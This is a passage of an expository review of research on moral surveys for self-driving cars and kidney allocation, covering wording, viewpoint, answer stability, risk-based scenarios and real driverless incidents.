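Anyone who uses a moral survey assumes that people would have answered in much the same way if the researcher had changed the wording, shown the crash from another viewpoint or asked on another day. A manufacturer cannot forecast public reaction from a survey if a small change of wording reverses the result. A machine that learns from people's answers will also learn any effects of wording, viewpoint or timing on those answers. Answers that depend on morally irrelevant details are poor evidence of what is right, and people who lose a vote have good reason to complain if another wording would have produced the opposite result. CREP's developers want researchers to screen for such effects, but screening only helps if enough answers pass.

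### When equality is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine website who thought a car should ignore a pedestrian's sex could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the lack of such an option had affected the results. Their first study surveyed 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. Participants answered eight questions about how self-driving cars should behave, one for each of the website's factors except species. About half, chosen at random, had only two answers to choose from, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

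When participants had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched the website's, and 87.7% saved women over men. When they could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally, 97.9% chose this for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

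The two groups of participants may not have disagreed. Someone can believe that cars should ignore sex and still save women if forced to choose. A forced choice shows which option people favor, but not whether they want a car to act on that preference.

The option to treat people equally did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for a second study, of 843 Americans. The new version said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

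In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One used only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This is weak evidence about any single feature, because a participant who wanted cars to favour children but not the rich had to accept both preferences or reject both.

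Bigman and Gray also asked readers to imagine that the website had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted to share the road with racist cars. Bigman and Gray made the same argument about sex, age and class.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In a reply published alongside the critique in *Nature*, Awad and colleagues accepted that visitors could not state a preference for equality, but pointed out that people could have acted on one by ignoring age and choosing on some other ground. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results.

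If nearly all visitors had ignored age, its average effect on their choices would have been close to zero. But the measured effect (an AMCE of 0.49) would be the same if 49% of them always spared the young and 51% ignored age. Visitors who favoured equality may also not have realised that they could express it by ignoring age.

The team's second argument was about wording. They suggested that Bigman and Gray could have described equal treatment just as accurately by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. They also concluded from comparing the first two studies that the less attractive wording in the second had lowered support for equality by roughly 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording probably explains much of this drop, but the second study also recruited from a different source, Mechanical Turk, and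 had no British participants.

The team then reported some of its own unpublished data. After judging 13 crashes, visitors to the Moral Machine could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant that the car should treat them equally. The program estimated each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team data from 585,531 people.

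Those visitors' slider settings mostly matched the choices they had made about crashes, except on social status. In the crashes, they had tended to spare people of high status, but on the sliders they most often chose equality. The team thought the crash choices might have revealed a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on, which is close to what Bigman and Gray had argued.

| Factor | Bigman and Gray's participants, with equality as an option | Moral Machine visitors, using sliders |
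|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% for equality (93% with the second wording) | Equality most common |
| Fitness | 89% for equality (second wording) | Equality most common |
| Social status | 85% for equality (second wording) | Equality most common |
| Age | About 80% for equality (first wording) | Strong preference for the young |
| Obeying the law | 53% for sparing the law-abiding (second wording) | Strong preference for the law-abiding |
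| Number of people | Equality not the most common answer | Strong preference for saving more |

Bigman and Gray showed that a forced choice can suggest support for a policy that hardly anyone wants. The evidence is convincing for sex, fitness and status, because most people also favored equal treatment when the Moral Machine team asked them using sliders. The team showed that the size of this majority depends on how researchers describe equality. Data from both groups of researchers also suggest that people want a car to save more lives.

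The two methods still give different results on age, and neither settles the matter. The slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices. A visitor who had spared the young in most crashes therefore found it already on the side of the young, and may have moved it less than she would have from the middle. The team also separately analyzed the sliders that visitors had moved, but those had started from the same estimates. In the other survey, it was easy to agree that a car should treat people equally, and agreeing makes a good impression. The statement also doesn't specify what equal treatment would mean in a particular crash. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, ignoring age probably means hitting the child, and some of the 80% who agreed might not have accepted that.

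Researchers could test whether support for ignoring age is stable by starting every slider in the middle, varying the wording at random and telling some participants who would die under each rule. If support stayed near 80%, regulators could be fairly confident in it. If it fell sharply, one explanation might be that people's preferences about self-driving cars are still fragmented and inconsistent, a possibility the team considered in their reply.

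### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

A picture of a crash also has to show it from a particular viewpoint. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, American participants decided whether a car should kill its only passenger or a single pedestrian. The researchers asked them to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and gave them either 5 or 30 seconds to answer.

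Most people spared the pedestrian, whichever viewpoint they imagined. Those who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who imagined being the pedestrian. Time made a larger difference. People sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of quick decisions and 36.5% of slower ones. In the second study, the car was heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger, rather than towards the pedestrian. This change had no significant effect, so a simple preference for swerving or staying on course does not explain the results.

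The gap between quick and slow answers grew when the third study put a second passenger in the car. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3% of those in a hurry would sacrifice the pedestrian to save two passengers, compared with 60.0% of those with more time. The groups had fewer than 50 people on average, so the exact figures are unreliable. Frank and colleagues thought people in a hurry follow a simple rule against harming pedestrians, while people with more time count lives.

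Some of the difference may come from how the researchers selected the data. They excluded people in the quick group who took more than seven seconds and people in the slow group who took less, which removed about a quarter of the first study's participants. Someone who decides quickly would remain in the quick group but be excluded from the slow one, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of people.

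The seventh study avoided this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each judged 28 crashes from all three viewpoints. If they ran out of time on a crash, they saw it again later, and the researchers excluded nobody. Viewpoint and time both still mattered:

| Imagined role | Pedestrians sacrificed, with under 5 seconds to decide | Pedestrians sacrificed, with up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
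| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

Viewpoint mattered less in the online studies. When Frank and colleagues combined all six, answers differed significantly between viewpoints only among people who had to answer quickly. Time to think may therefore reduce the effect of viewpoint, but the laboratory results suggest that the effect does not disappear. The laboratory participants may have paid more attention to their role because they knew it had changed.

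In the online studies, observers' answers were closer to the passengers' than to the pedestrians', even though observers had nothing at stake. Frank and colleagues suggested that participants, most of whom regularly travelled by car, found it easier to imagine being inside one. A survey that gives people no role may therefore mostly collect judgments made from a passenger's point of view.

Small details of the pictures influenced people too. In the fifth study, participants were more willing to kill the pedestrian if the passenger sat in the back seat instead of the front. Among those who imagined being the passenger, the share willing to do so rose from 18.4% to 44.9%. The car drove itself in both versions, so the passenger was equally responsible in either seat.

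In the sixth study, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. The researchers had expected the opposite, and realised that participants might have thought the red light was for the car. When the laboratory study used a clearer picture with a green light for the car, participants were much more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red. A designer who had relied on responses to the first picture would have got the public's view backwards.

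### Judging crashes in virtual reality

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, tried to make viewpoint more vivid by showing 184 German speakers animated crashes in virtual reality. Each participant watched from inside the car, from among the pedestrians or as an uninvolved observer, and saw either self-driving cars or human drivers throughout. After watching both possible outcomes, participants chose the more acceptable one and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

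Viewpoint affected these choices in only one situation, where the car could either drive off a cliff or hit two pedestrians. People in the car were less willing to go over the cliff than pedestrians or observers were. When the car could hit a parked van instead of the pedestrians, nearly everyone thought it should, perhaps because the car's occupants seemed likely to survive. The answers therefore seem to depend on viewpoint mainly when people's own lives are clearly at stake.

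Another situation made participants weigh age against the number of people at risk, which the Moral Machine hardly ever did. The car had to endanger either a group that included children or a larger group of adults. In the smaller version, a child and an adult stood on one side and three adults on the other. The researchers' statistical model estimated a 71% chance that a participant would rather endanger the all-adult group, and viewpoint made no significant difference. This suggests that many people would also spare a child rather than two elderly people, though nobody in the study was asked about the elderly. Participants were not very sure of their answers, with an average confidence of about 50.

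Observers were among the least confident in that situation, at about 36 whichever group they chose to endanger. Pedestrians who preferred to endanger the adults averaged between 55 and 59. Observers' low confidence suggests that their answers might be easy to change. It isn't necessarily a fault, since someone with no stake in the outcome may see more clearly how hard the choice is.

In a second study, 368 people watched simpler animations online. When the car could save pedestrians by swerving into a train and endangering its occupant, people judged a self-driving car in largely the same way from every viewpoint. They found swerving more acceptable when it would save two pedestrians than one. Viewpoint made more difference to their judgments of human drivers. Participants who saw the crash as pedestrians thought a driver should endanger himself even for one pedestrian, while observers thought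 so only when there were four. If this holds more generally, viewpoint may affect surveys about machines less than surveys about people.

Researchers can assign viewpoints at random and report the results for each. When the results agree across viewpoints, as they did for the parked van, designers can ignore viewpoint. When they differ, someone has to decide how much weight to give passengers and pedestrians, which the survey results cannot determine.

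### The same question on another day

Most moral surveys question each person only once. To find out how much this matters, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to choose between pairs of imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared every time. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

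In the second study, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when one patient had most of the advantages, but only 86% to 88% of the time on harder pairs. In one harder pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, so they disagreed with one another about this pair and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

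Misclicks do not explain the changes, because participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and corrected fewer than 2% of them. People also change their answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

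Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with many more people. They analysed the answers of 404 Americans who had completed at least three of five sessions, each with 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers measured each person's stability on a repeated pair as

stability = (number of times she gave her more common answer) / (number of times she saw the pair)

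Suppose a woman sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses the first patient eight times. Her stability is 0.8, and the researchers would say she changed her answer 20% of the time. A survey that asked her only once would have a one-in-five chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. These rates indicate more inconsistency than they seem to, because the measure cannot exceed 50% and even pure guessing would usually score below that. Someone who tossed a coin each time she saw a pair would usually get one side more often than the other, so she would appear to change her answer only about 34% of the time over six showings, or 38% over ten. On the least stable pair, participants therefore changed their answers more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

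The true figures may be even higher. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, about two-thirds did not complete three sessions, and those who did may have taken the questions more seriously.

Instability was greater on pairs that a participant found difficult, and among people who considered more of the patients' details. It was also slightly greater among people who took longer to answer. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the instability, since careless people would tend to answer quickly and use few details.

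### What instability does to a machine

Keswani and colleagues trained programs to predict participants' choices. They compared people whose answers and apparent priorities both stayed relatively stable with people for whom both shifted. Programs trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's answers together. It did worse overall, but its error rate differed by only 5 points between the groups.

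Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone chooses the first patient 80% of the time and varies at random, no program can predict her choice correctly more than 80% of the time. But for the unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as time passed after training, which suggests that some people's priorities were changing.

Random changes in people's answers only partly cancel out in a large survey, because they also make majorities look smaller. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two patients and 30% prefer the second, but everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. The survey will record 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% for the first patient. The gap between the patients shrinks from 40 points to 28, however many people take part. The majority still wins, so a kidney exchange that uses survey weights only to break ties might choose the same patients. A self-driving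 car that has to weigh a preference for the young against a preference for saving more people could go wrong, because people may answer one kind of question less consistently than the other.

Programs that choose each question based on earlier answers face an additional risk, since an answer the respondent would not repeat can lead the program to choose later questions poorly. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises designers to consider, before using this method, how much people's preferences and answers are likely to vary.

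### How people reason about kidneys

Choices alone do not show why someone wavered. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans, asking each to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. The participants discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers.

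Participants simplified the hard pairs in different ways. Some ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list. Others went through the facts in order of importance and chose a patient based on the first that clearly separated the two. Others gave each patient points and added them up. Half the participants used cut-offs or similar rules for at least some facts. One participant cared whether a patient had any children to support but not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible for one child or for two.

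A program that gives each fact a fixed weight, as the voting system for self-driving cars does, would misrepresent this participant's view by counting a second child as much as the first. Her method could also make her answers look unstable even though her view is consistent. If the other facts balance out, she has no reason to choose a patient with two children over a patient with one, so she might pick either on a given day.

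While explaining their views, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after a transplant should not count, but when he compared two patients, he took it as a sign of their quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted more information. If a survey leaves out such information, people may make different assumptions each time.

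Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they are evidence that people sometimes change an answer because of a reason they had not thought of before. A researcher who treated every change as an error would miss this.

### Telling noise from moral learning

Suppose Dina and Eva each see the same pair of patients ten times, twice in each of five sessions, and each chooses the first patient six times. Dina's four choices of the second patient are scattered across the sessions. Eva chooses the second patient throughout the first two sessions and the first patient after that. Both have a stability of 0.6, but a machine should probably treat them differently. Dina seems to have no firm preference. Eva may have learned something, and a program that averaged her answers would represent her as nearly undecided when she has made up her mind.

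Knowing the order of a person's answers helps but doesn't settle which ones a machine should follow. In the study of 404 people, participants with relatively stable answers tended to rely more and more on the fact they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggested that these participants might have worked out what they really cared about, in which case a machine should follow their later answers. Or they might have grown tired and stopped reading the other facts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Participants with unstable answers kept using many facts in every session, either because they had not yet formed a view or because they thought each case should be considered separately.

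Computer scientists can give recent choices more weight if people are learning, or train a program to tolerate random errors if people are inconsistent. As Keswani and colleagues point out, a designer has to know which is happening before she can choose between these methods, and she can't tell from a record of choices alone.

Asking people for their reasons could provide some of that information. At the end of the last session, a researcher might show Eva her conflicting answers and ask which she stands by and what changed her mind. If Eva says she came to see years of life as more important than time on the waiting list, her answers to other pairs should show the same shift. This check is necessary because people do not always describe their reasoning accurately. In the interviews, some participants confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend to a hospital.

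Experiments could separate the explanations more directly. To detect fatigue, researchers could place the repeated pairs early in the session for some people and late for others. They could also let people say that two patients have an equal claim, which would distinguish indifference from confusion. To look for learning, they could give a random half of the participants a relevant fact or argument and question everyone again a month later. A change that lasted and spread to similar cases would be hard to dismiss as noise. But bad arguments can persuade people too, so someone would still have to judge the argument itself to decide whether the change was for the better.

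Repeating a whole survey would be expensive, but researchers could ask each person just a few of the hardest questions again, since people answer the easy ones almost identically every time. Designers also need the most guidance on the hard questions, because doctors, engineers and the public already agree about the easy ones.

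## Do survey scenarios match the decisions that machines make?

Even if people answer a moral question consistently, their answers can guide a designer only if her machine has to make the decision the question describes. Critics of crash surveys doubt that self-driving cars often face the decisions in those surveys.

### What crash scenarios leave out

In the running example of the child and the two elderly people, the car has only two options, whoever it hits will die, and it knows exactly who is in the road. The example leaves out how fast the car had been going and whether its owner had skipped a brake inspection. The Moral Machine's scenarios were much the same, except that some showed whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Moral Machine's creators as admitting that perfect recognition and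 certain deaths were technologically unrealistic. They had assumed both to keep the project manageable.

Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), reviews the objections to such scenarios. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that a car about to hit someone should always brake hard and not swerve. Tyres have limited grip, so turning leaves less for braking. Braking also makes death less certain. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out eight metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If it brakes at once, it will still hit the pedestrian, but at about 29 km/h, a speed that most pedestrians survive.

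Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a crash can easily be both unavoidable and under control. A car that can still weigh its options and steer accurately towards one of two groups of people could probably avoid both.

These objections suggest that crash dilemmas are rare, but brakes sometimes fail. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, add that a rule to brake and never swerve is itself an ethical position. They imagine a child stepping out from behind parked cars, too close for an approaching car to stop, next to an empty pavement. The car should clearly mount the pavement, although the law forbids driving there. If an adult is walking on the pavement, the designer faces a dilemma. Yet in a survey that Tolmeijer and colleagues cite, people preferred a car to stay in its lane and brake, even when another action would have done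 more good.

### Driving as a series of small risks

A driving system, like the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, keeps comparing possible paths and adjusting the car's speed and lane position. It seldom makes a single major choice. Its estimates of what is around the car are also uncertain, so a shape beside a parked van may turn out to be a child, a short adult or a rubbish bin.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes patents by Google and its sister company Waymo for comparing a car's possible actions. For each action, the car multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. The patents don't specify who decides how large each harm is.

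Another Google patent covers the car's position in its lane. A self-driving car between a truck and a small car could move away from the truck and closer to the small car, because hitting the truck would be worse. That may be safest overall, but the people in the small car bear more of the risk, and Noah Goodall uses the patent as an example of unequal benefit in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). (A patent shows what engineers have considered, and does not prove that any car on the road behaves this way.)

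An engineer can't learn how to handle probabilities from answers about deaths that are certain to happen. Krügel and Uhl point out that someone who prefers one death to two might still hesitate between a one-in-two chance that one person dies and a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against about 0.67), but the second makes it more likely that nobody dies.

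Multiplying harm by probability also ignores how a risk is spread. A one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing each of 10,000 people both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Goodall suggests that the weight given to a risk should rise much faster than its probability, which would make endangering the one person worse. A survey in which every death is certain can't show whether the public agrees.

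### The statistical trolley problem

Defenders of crash surveys reply that the trade-offs still arise statistically, because small shifts in risk add up to deaths over millions of trips. The Moral Machine's creators made this argument with an example of a truck and a cyclist. Krügel and Uhl call such situations "statistical trolleys" and cite *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan.

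Suppose a country's self-driving cars overtake cyclists 100 million times a year on roads with oncoming traffic. Engineers have to choose how much room the cars leave.

| Gap between car and cyclist | Cyclists killed per year | Car passengers killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.3 m | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.6 m | 2 | 6 | 8 |

When the cars leave a gap of 1.3 metres as they overtake cyclists, they cause one death for every 12.5 million times they overtake. Someone watching a single car would see nothing like a dilemma. But if the engineers widened the gap to 1.6 metres, three fewer cyclists and three more passengers would die each year. The engineers can't avoid this choice, because the cars have to leave some gap.

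This still differs from a trolley case in ways that could change people's answers. Nobody knows who will die, and the same person may cycle one day and ride in a car the next. The engineers also have more than two options. Suppose the cars could slow down and wait for a better moment, which would take five seconds each time and reduce the deaths at 1.3 metres from eight to five. The delays would add up to about 139,000 hours a year, or 46,000 hours for each life saved. Whether saving three lives justifies that delay is also a moral question, but the Moral Machine's format could not cover it.

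Krügel and Uhl think that answers to crash surveys carry over to everyday traffic only if one views traffic in this statistical way. They object that this view neglects a possible trade-off between how likely a collision is and how much harm it would do. For example, a car might stay further from a full minibus even if that slightly raised its chance of hitting something.

### Driving in virtual reality

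Some researchers have tried to make the task more realistic by having people drive in virtual reality. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear headsets and drive down a suburban road until obstacles appeared in both lanes, or sometimes in only one. There were 17 kinds of obstacle, including objects, animals and people. Participants had either four seconds or one second to choose a lane.

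The researchers tested whether they could predict these choices by giving each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". Leaving aside small adjustments for the lane, their model was

P(driver spares A and hits B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

where v_A and v_B are the values of the two obstacles. A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicted that drivers would spare the boy 65.5% of the time. When tested on choices that the researchers had not used to fit it, the model was right 91.6% of the time if drivers had four seconds and 80.8% if they had one. A model with a separate estimate for every pair of obstacles did slightly worse, at 89.3% and 78.8%, because there were too few choices to estimate so many numbers.

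Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that such scales could work in real self-driving cars. But the model's 91.6% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because many of the choices were easy, such as hitting an object to spare a person. A cruder model that gave every individual human the same value was right 91.2% of the time. We may therefore learn little from the scale about how people choose between a child and an adult. The researchers also excluded three people who mostly chose the opposite of what the model predicted, which raised its accuracy slightly.

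Lack of time also caused plain mistakes. When one lane was empty, drivers still hit the obstacle in the other lane 2.8% of the time with four seconds to decide and 12% of the time with one second. The researchers took this as an argument for letting software decide in emergencies.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar simulator with 189 people. Only seven of them hit two people to spare one. Drivers usually spared the younger person, and most were willing to drive onto a pavement and hit one pedestrian to save several people in the road. In another test, they could drive off a cliff to save a group. The model that best fitted their choices had them do so once the group reached five, and about half did so even for the smallest number. (Bergmann and colleagues seem to describe the same experiment,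 so their paper is not independent support.)

Participants were in no danger when they drove off a virtual cliff, so their willingness to do it is hard to interpret. Some also said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that a driver who believed this might have hit the group to stop the car, expecting injuries but no deaths. That driver would have been comparing risks, although the researchers had designed a choice between the driver's death and other people's.

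Virtual reality mainly changed what participants saw. Neither simulator let them brake, and both limited them to two lanes. Virtual reality may not change the answers much, either. *How does the method change what we measure?* compares it with written descriptions of traffic dilemmas and reports largely the same choices. The difference can be much larger outside traffic. Sütfeld and colleagues cite a study of the footbridge case in which about 10% of people who read a description said they would push the man, while up to 70% of those in virtual reality did.

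### Asking people about risk

Other researchers have kept the surveys simple but made the outcomes uncertain. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the risk of injury made an important difference to their choices.

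In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether a car should only make accidents as unlikely as possible or also consider how bad they would be. Participants cared about both, according to Krügel's thesis. Krügel and Uhl (2024) applied the question to ordinary driving. They showed each of 1,807 Germans, in a sample representative by age, sex and region, one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could drag the car to any of 99 positions. Krügel and Uhl told them that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that the car was more likely to hit whichever road user was closer. The middle position made a collision least likely.

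When each of the other cars had one passenger, participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they moved it modestly towards the car with fewer people. On the researchers' fitted line, increasing the passengers in one car from one to five, while the other still had one, shifted the self-driving car by roughly nine of the 99 positions. Participants saw the risks as red bars of varying size, so the result shows which way people would move the car but not how they would weigh exact probabilities.

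People who imagined themselves in the self-driving car still accepted extra risk for the sake of others, and they positioned the car in about the same place as people who imagined it empty. To check that participants hadn't misunderstood, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back, and 99 of 108 correctly said the middle was the safest position for the car.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma Bonnefon and colleagues found may be milder when people face small risks instead of certain death. That is plausible, since many people would enter a burning building to rescue a child if they had a good chance of getting out. But Krügel and Uhl asked people where the car should drive, not which car they would buy, and people in the 2015 surveys put themselves first mainly when asked about buying.

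Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Every collision in the study killed everyone involved, so participants had no reason to treat cyclists as more fragile. In real crashes, a cyclist is much more likely to die than the driver who hits her, so the study probably understates how much room people would give cyclists. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences across countries. If that result holds up, countries may find it easier to agree on how cars should handle everyday risks than on whom they should hit in a crash.

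### Adding the driver's history

Crash surveys seldom describe what happened before the emergency. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, tested how much such details matter in minor traffic incidents. In one of their stories, a parent driving a child to school approaches a yellow light. The story has eight versions, covering every combination of the parent's character (caring or abusive), the act (stopping or speeding up to beat the red) and the outcome (the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident).

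In the first study, 457 professional ethicists each judged two stories, which they either read or watched as computer animations. They rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). In the second, 146 students each watched and judged 15 videos in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much higher participants rated the better version of each feature.

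| Comparison | Ethicists who read the story | Ethicists who watched it | Students (personal view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver rather than bad | 1.06 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| Obeying a traffic rule rather than breaking it | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Good outcome rather than bad | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Psychologists often express such differences in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's *d*, and usually treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. The driver's character had a large effect on both the ethicists (1.21) and the students (1.16). The outcome had an effect of 0.53 on the ethicists and 0.26 on the students. Obeying the rule had an effect of 0.07 on the ethicists and 0.31 on the students.

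The ethicists' low figure for rules combines two opposite preferences. Ethicists who watched the stories preferred drivers who obeyed the traffic rules, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke them. Cecchini and colleagues had no convincing explanation, but suggested that readers might have seen the offences as trivial. A designer who wanted to know whether a car may ever break a traffic rule would therefore get opposite answers from ethicists, depending on whether they watched or read the stories.

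The moral theory each ethicist preferred made no significant difference to their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues took this as a sign that engineers could base the design of cars on shared moral judgments. But nobody's life was at stake in these scenarios, and moral theories tend to differ most when saving one person means letting another die.

All the drivers in the stories were human, and the bad ones did very bad things that a machine can't do, such as abusing a child or being cruel to a stray dog. Cecchini and colleagues think people might read character into the way a self-driving car accelerates or behaves at a junction, but they haven't tested this.

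### Do crash dilemmas create false expectations?

Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that debates about trolley problems mislead people about what self-driving cars can do. They showed 406 online participants pictures of cars about to hit pedestrians and let them answer "no preference" as well as "swerve" or "continue". Participants chose "swerve" 62.5% of the time, "continue" 18.6% and "no preference" 18.9%. A 15-second time limit raised the share of "swerve" answers from about 61% to 64%. Viewpoint had no significant effect in this survey, although it did in the virtual-reality experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues.

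Participants then read six descriptions of self-driving cars and rated how likely they would be to use each one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.56 after neutral technical information, 0.43 after information about crashes, and 0.69 after information about the cars' benefits and how often human drivers crash. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, so some of the change may have come from learning more with each description.

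These results show that people's willingness to use the cars depends heavily on what they have just read. They don't show that trolley problems mislead anyone, because the survey varied the facts people read about the cars, not whether they saw a dilemma. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) had already warned that people might come to believe that engineers program cars to target certain groups. The Moral Machine's creators found no sign that the dilemmas lowered people's opinion of the cars, but someone can like the cars and still have false beliefs about them. Researchers could test for such beliefs by asking people, before or after a crash survey, whether today's cars can tell a doctor from a homeless person.

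### What driverless services show

As of 2026, driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities, so researchers can study real incidents as well as imagined ones. Krügel describes early incidents in San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo received permission in August 2023 to carry paying passengers at any hour without safety drivers. Two months later, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres, and the company lost its licence. A Waymo car spent almost half a minute on the wrong side of the road to get past people on unicycles and scooters. Another stopped in the middle of a major junction during the morning rush hour.

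Krügel doesn't describe any of these cars as having to choose between victims. The Cruise incident raised the question of what a car should do once it has hit someone. According to Krügel, many self-driving cars can't reliably detect a collision, and the regulations don't require them to.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies mistakes in perceiving and classifying objects as the main way self-driving cars fail on the road. Waymo's published figures suggest that its cars have far fewer crashes involving injury or property damage than human drivers do, but self-driving cars have not yet driven enough miles to support strong claims about fatal crashes. Fatal crashes in which the car could have chosen a different victim must be rarer still and even harder to count.

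Crash rates alone can't show how often dilemmas occur. An investigator would need to know what else the car could have done, how likely each option was to hurt somebody, and when the car detected the danger. Companies could look for dilemmas in their cars' records of the paths the software evaluated and rejected. They would also have to include near misses, since a car may face a dilemma and avoid a crash by chance.

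If a fleet drove 200 million miles without meeting a dilemma, the true rate would still be very uncertain. By a standard statistical rule, it could be as high as three in 200 million miles, or one every 67 million. If all the cars in a country the size of the United States drove themselves, covering about three trillion miles a year, that rate would mean 45,000 dilemmas a year, though the true number might also be close to zero.

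### Questions that a survey can ask realistically

The most useful surveys would ask about choices that engineers already have to make and road users already understand. People who drive or cycle can judge how long a car should wait behind a cyclist before overtaking, whether it may cross a solid line to give the cyclist more room, and what it should do after a collision. In another of Krügel's projects, participants strongly wanted cars to detect collisions and respond properly, and said they would pay extra for the technology.

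Questions about whom to protect can be realistic too if they include probabilities. Sütfeld and colleagues ask whether a car should take a 5% risk of injuring a person to avoid almost certainly killing a dog. A survey could vary the 5% to find the point at which people's answers change.

Very small probabilities are harder to ask about, because few people have a feel for the difference between two deaths and five in 100 million cases of overtaking. Researchers could say that giving cyclists a wider gap would save three cyclists a year and kill three more passengers, but this would again present the risks as certain deaths. They could show some participants the probabilities and others the yearly deaths, and rely on the answers only if the two groups broadly agree.

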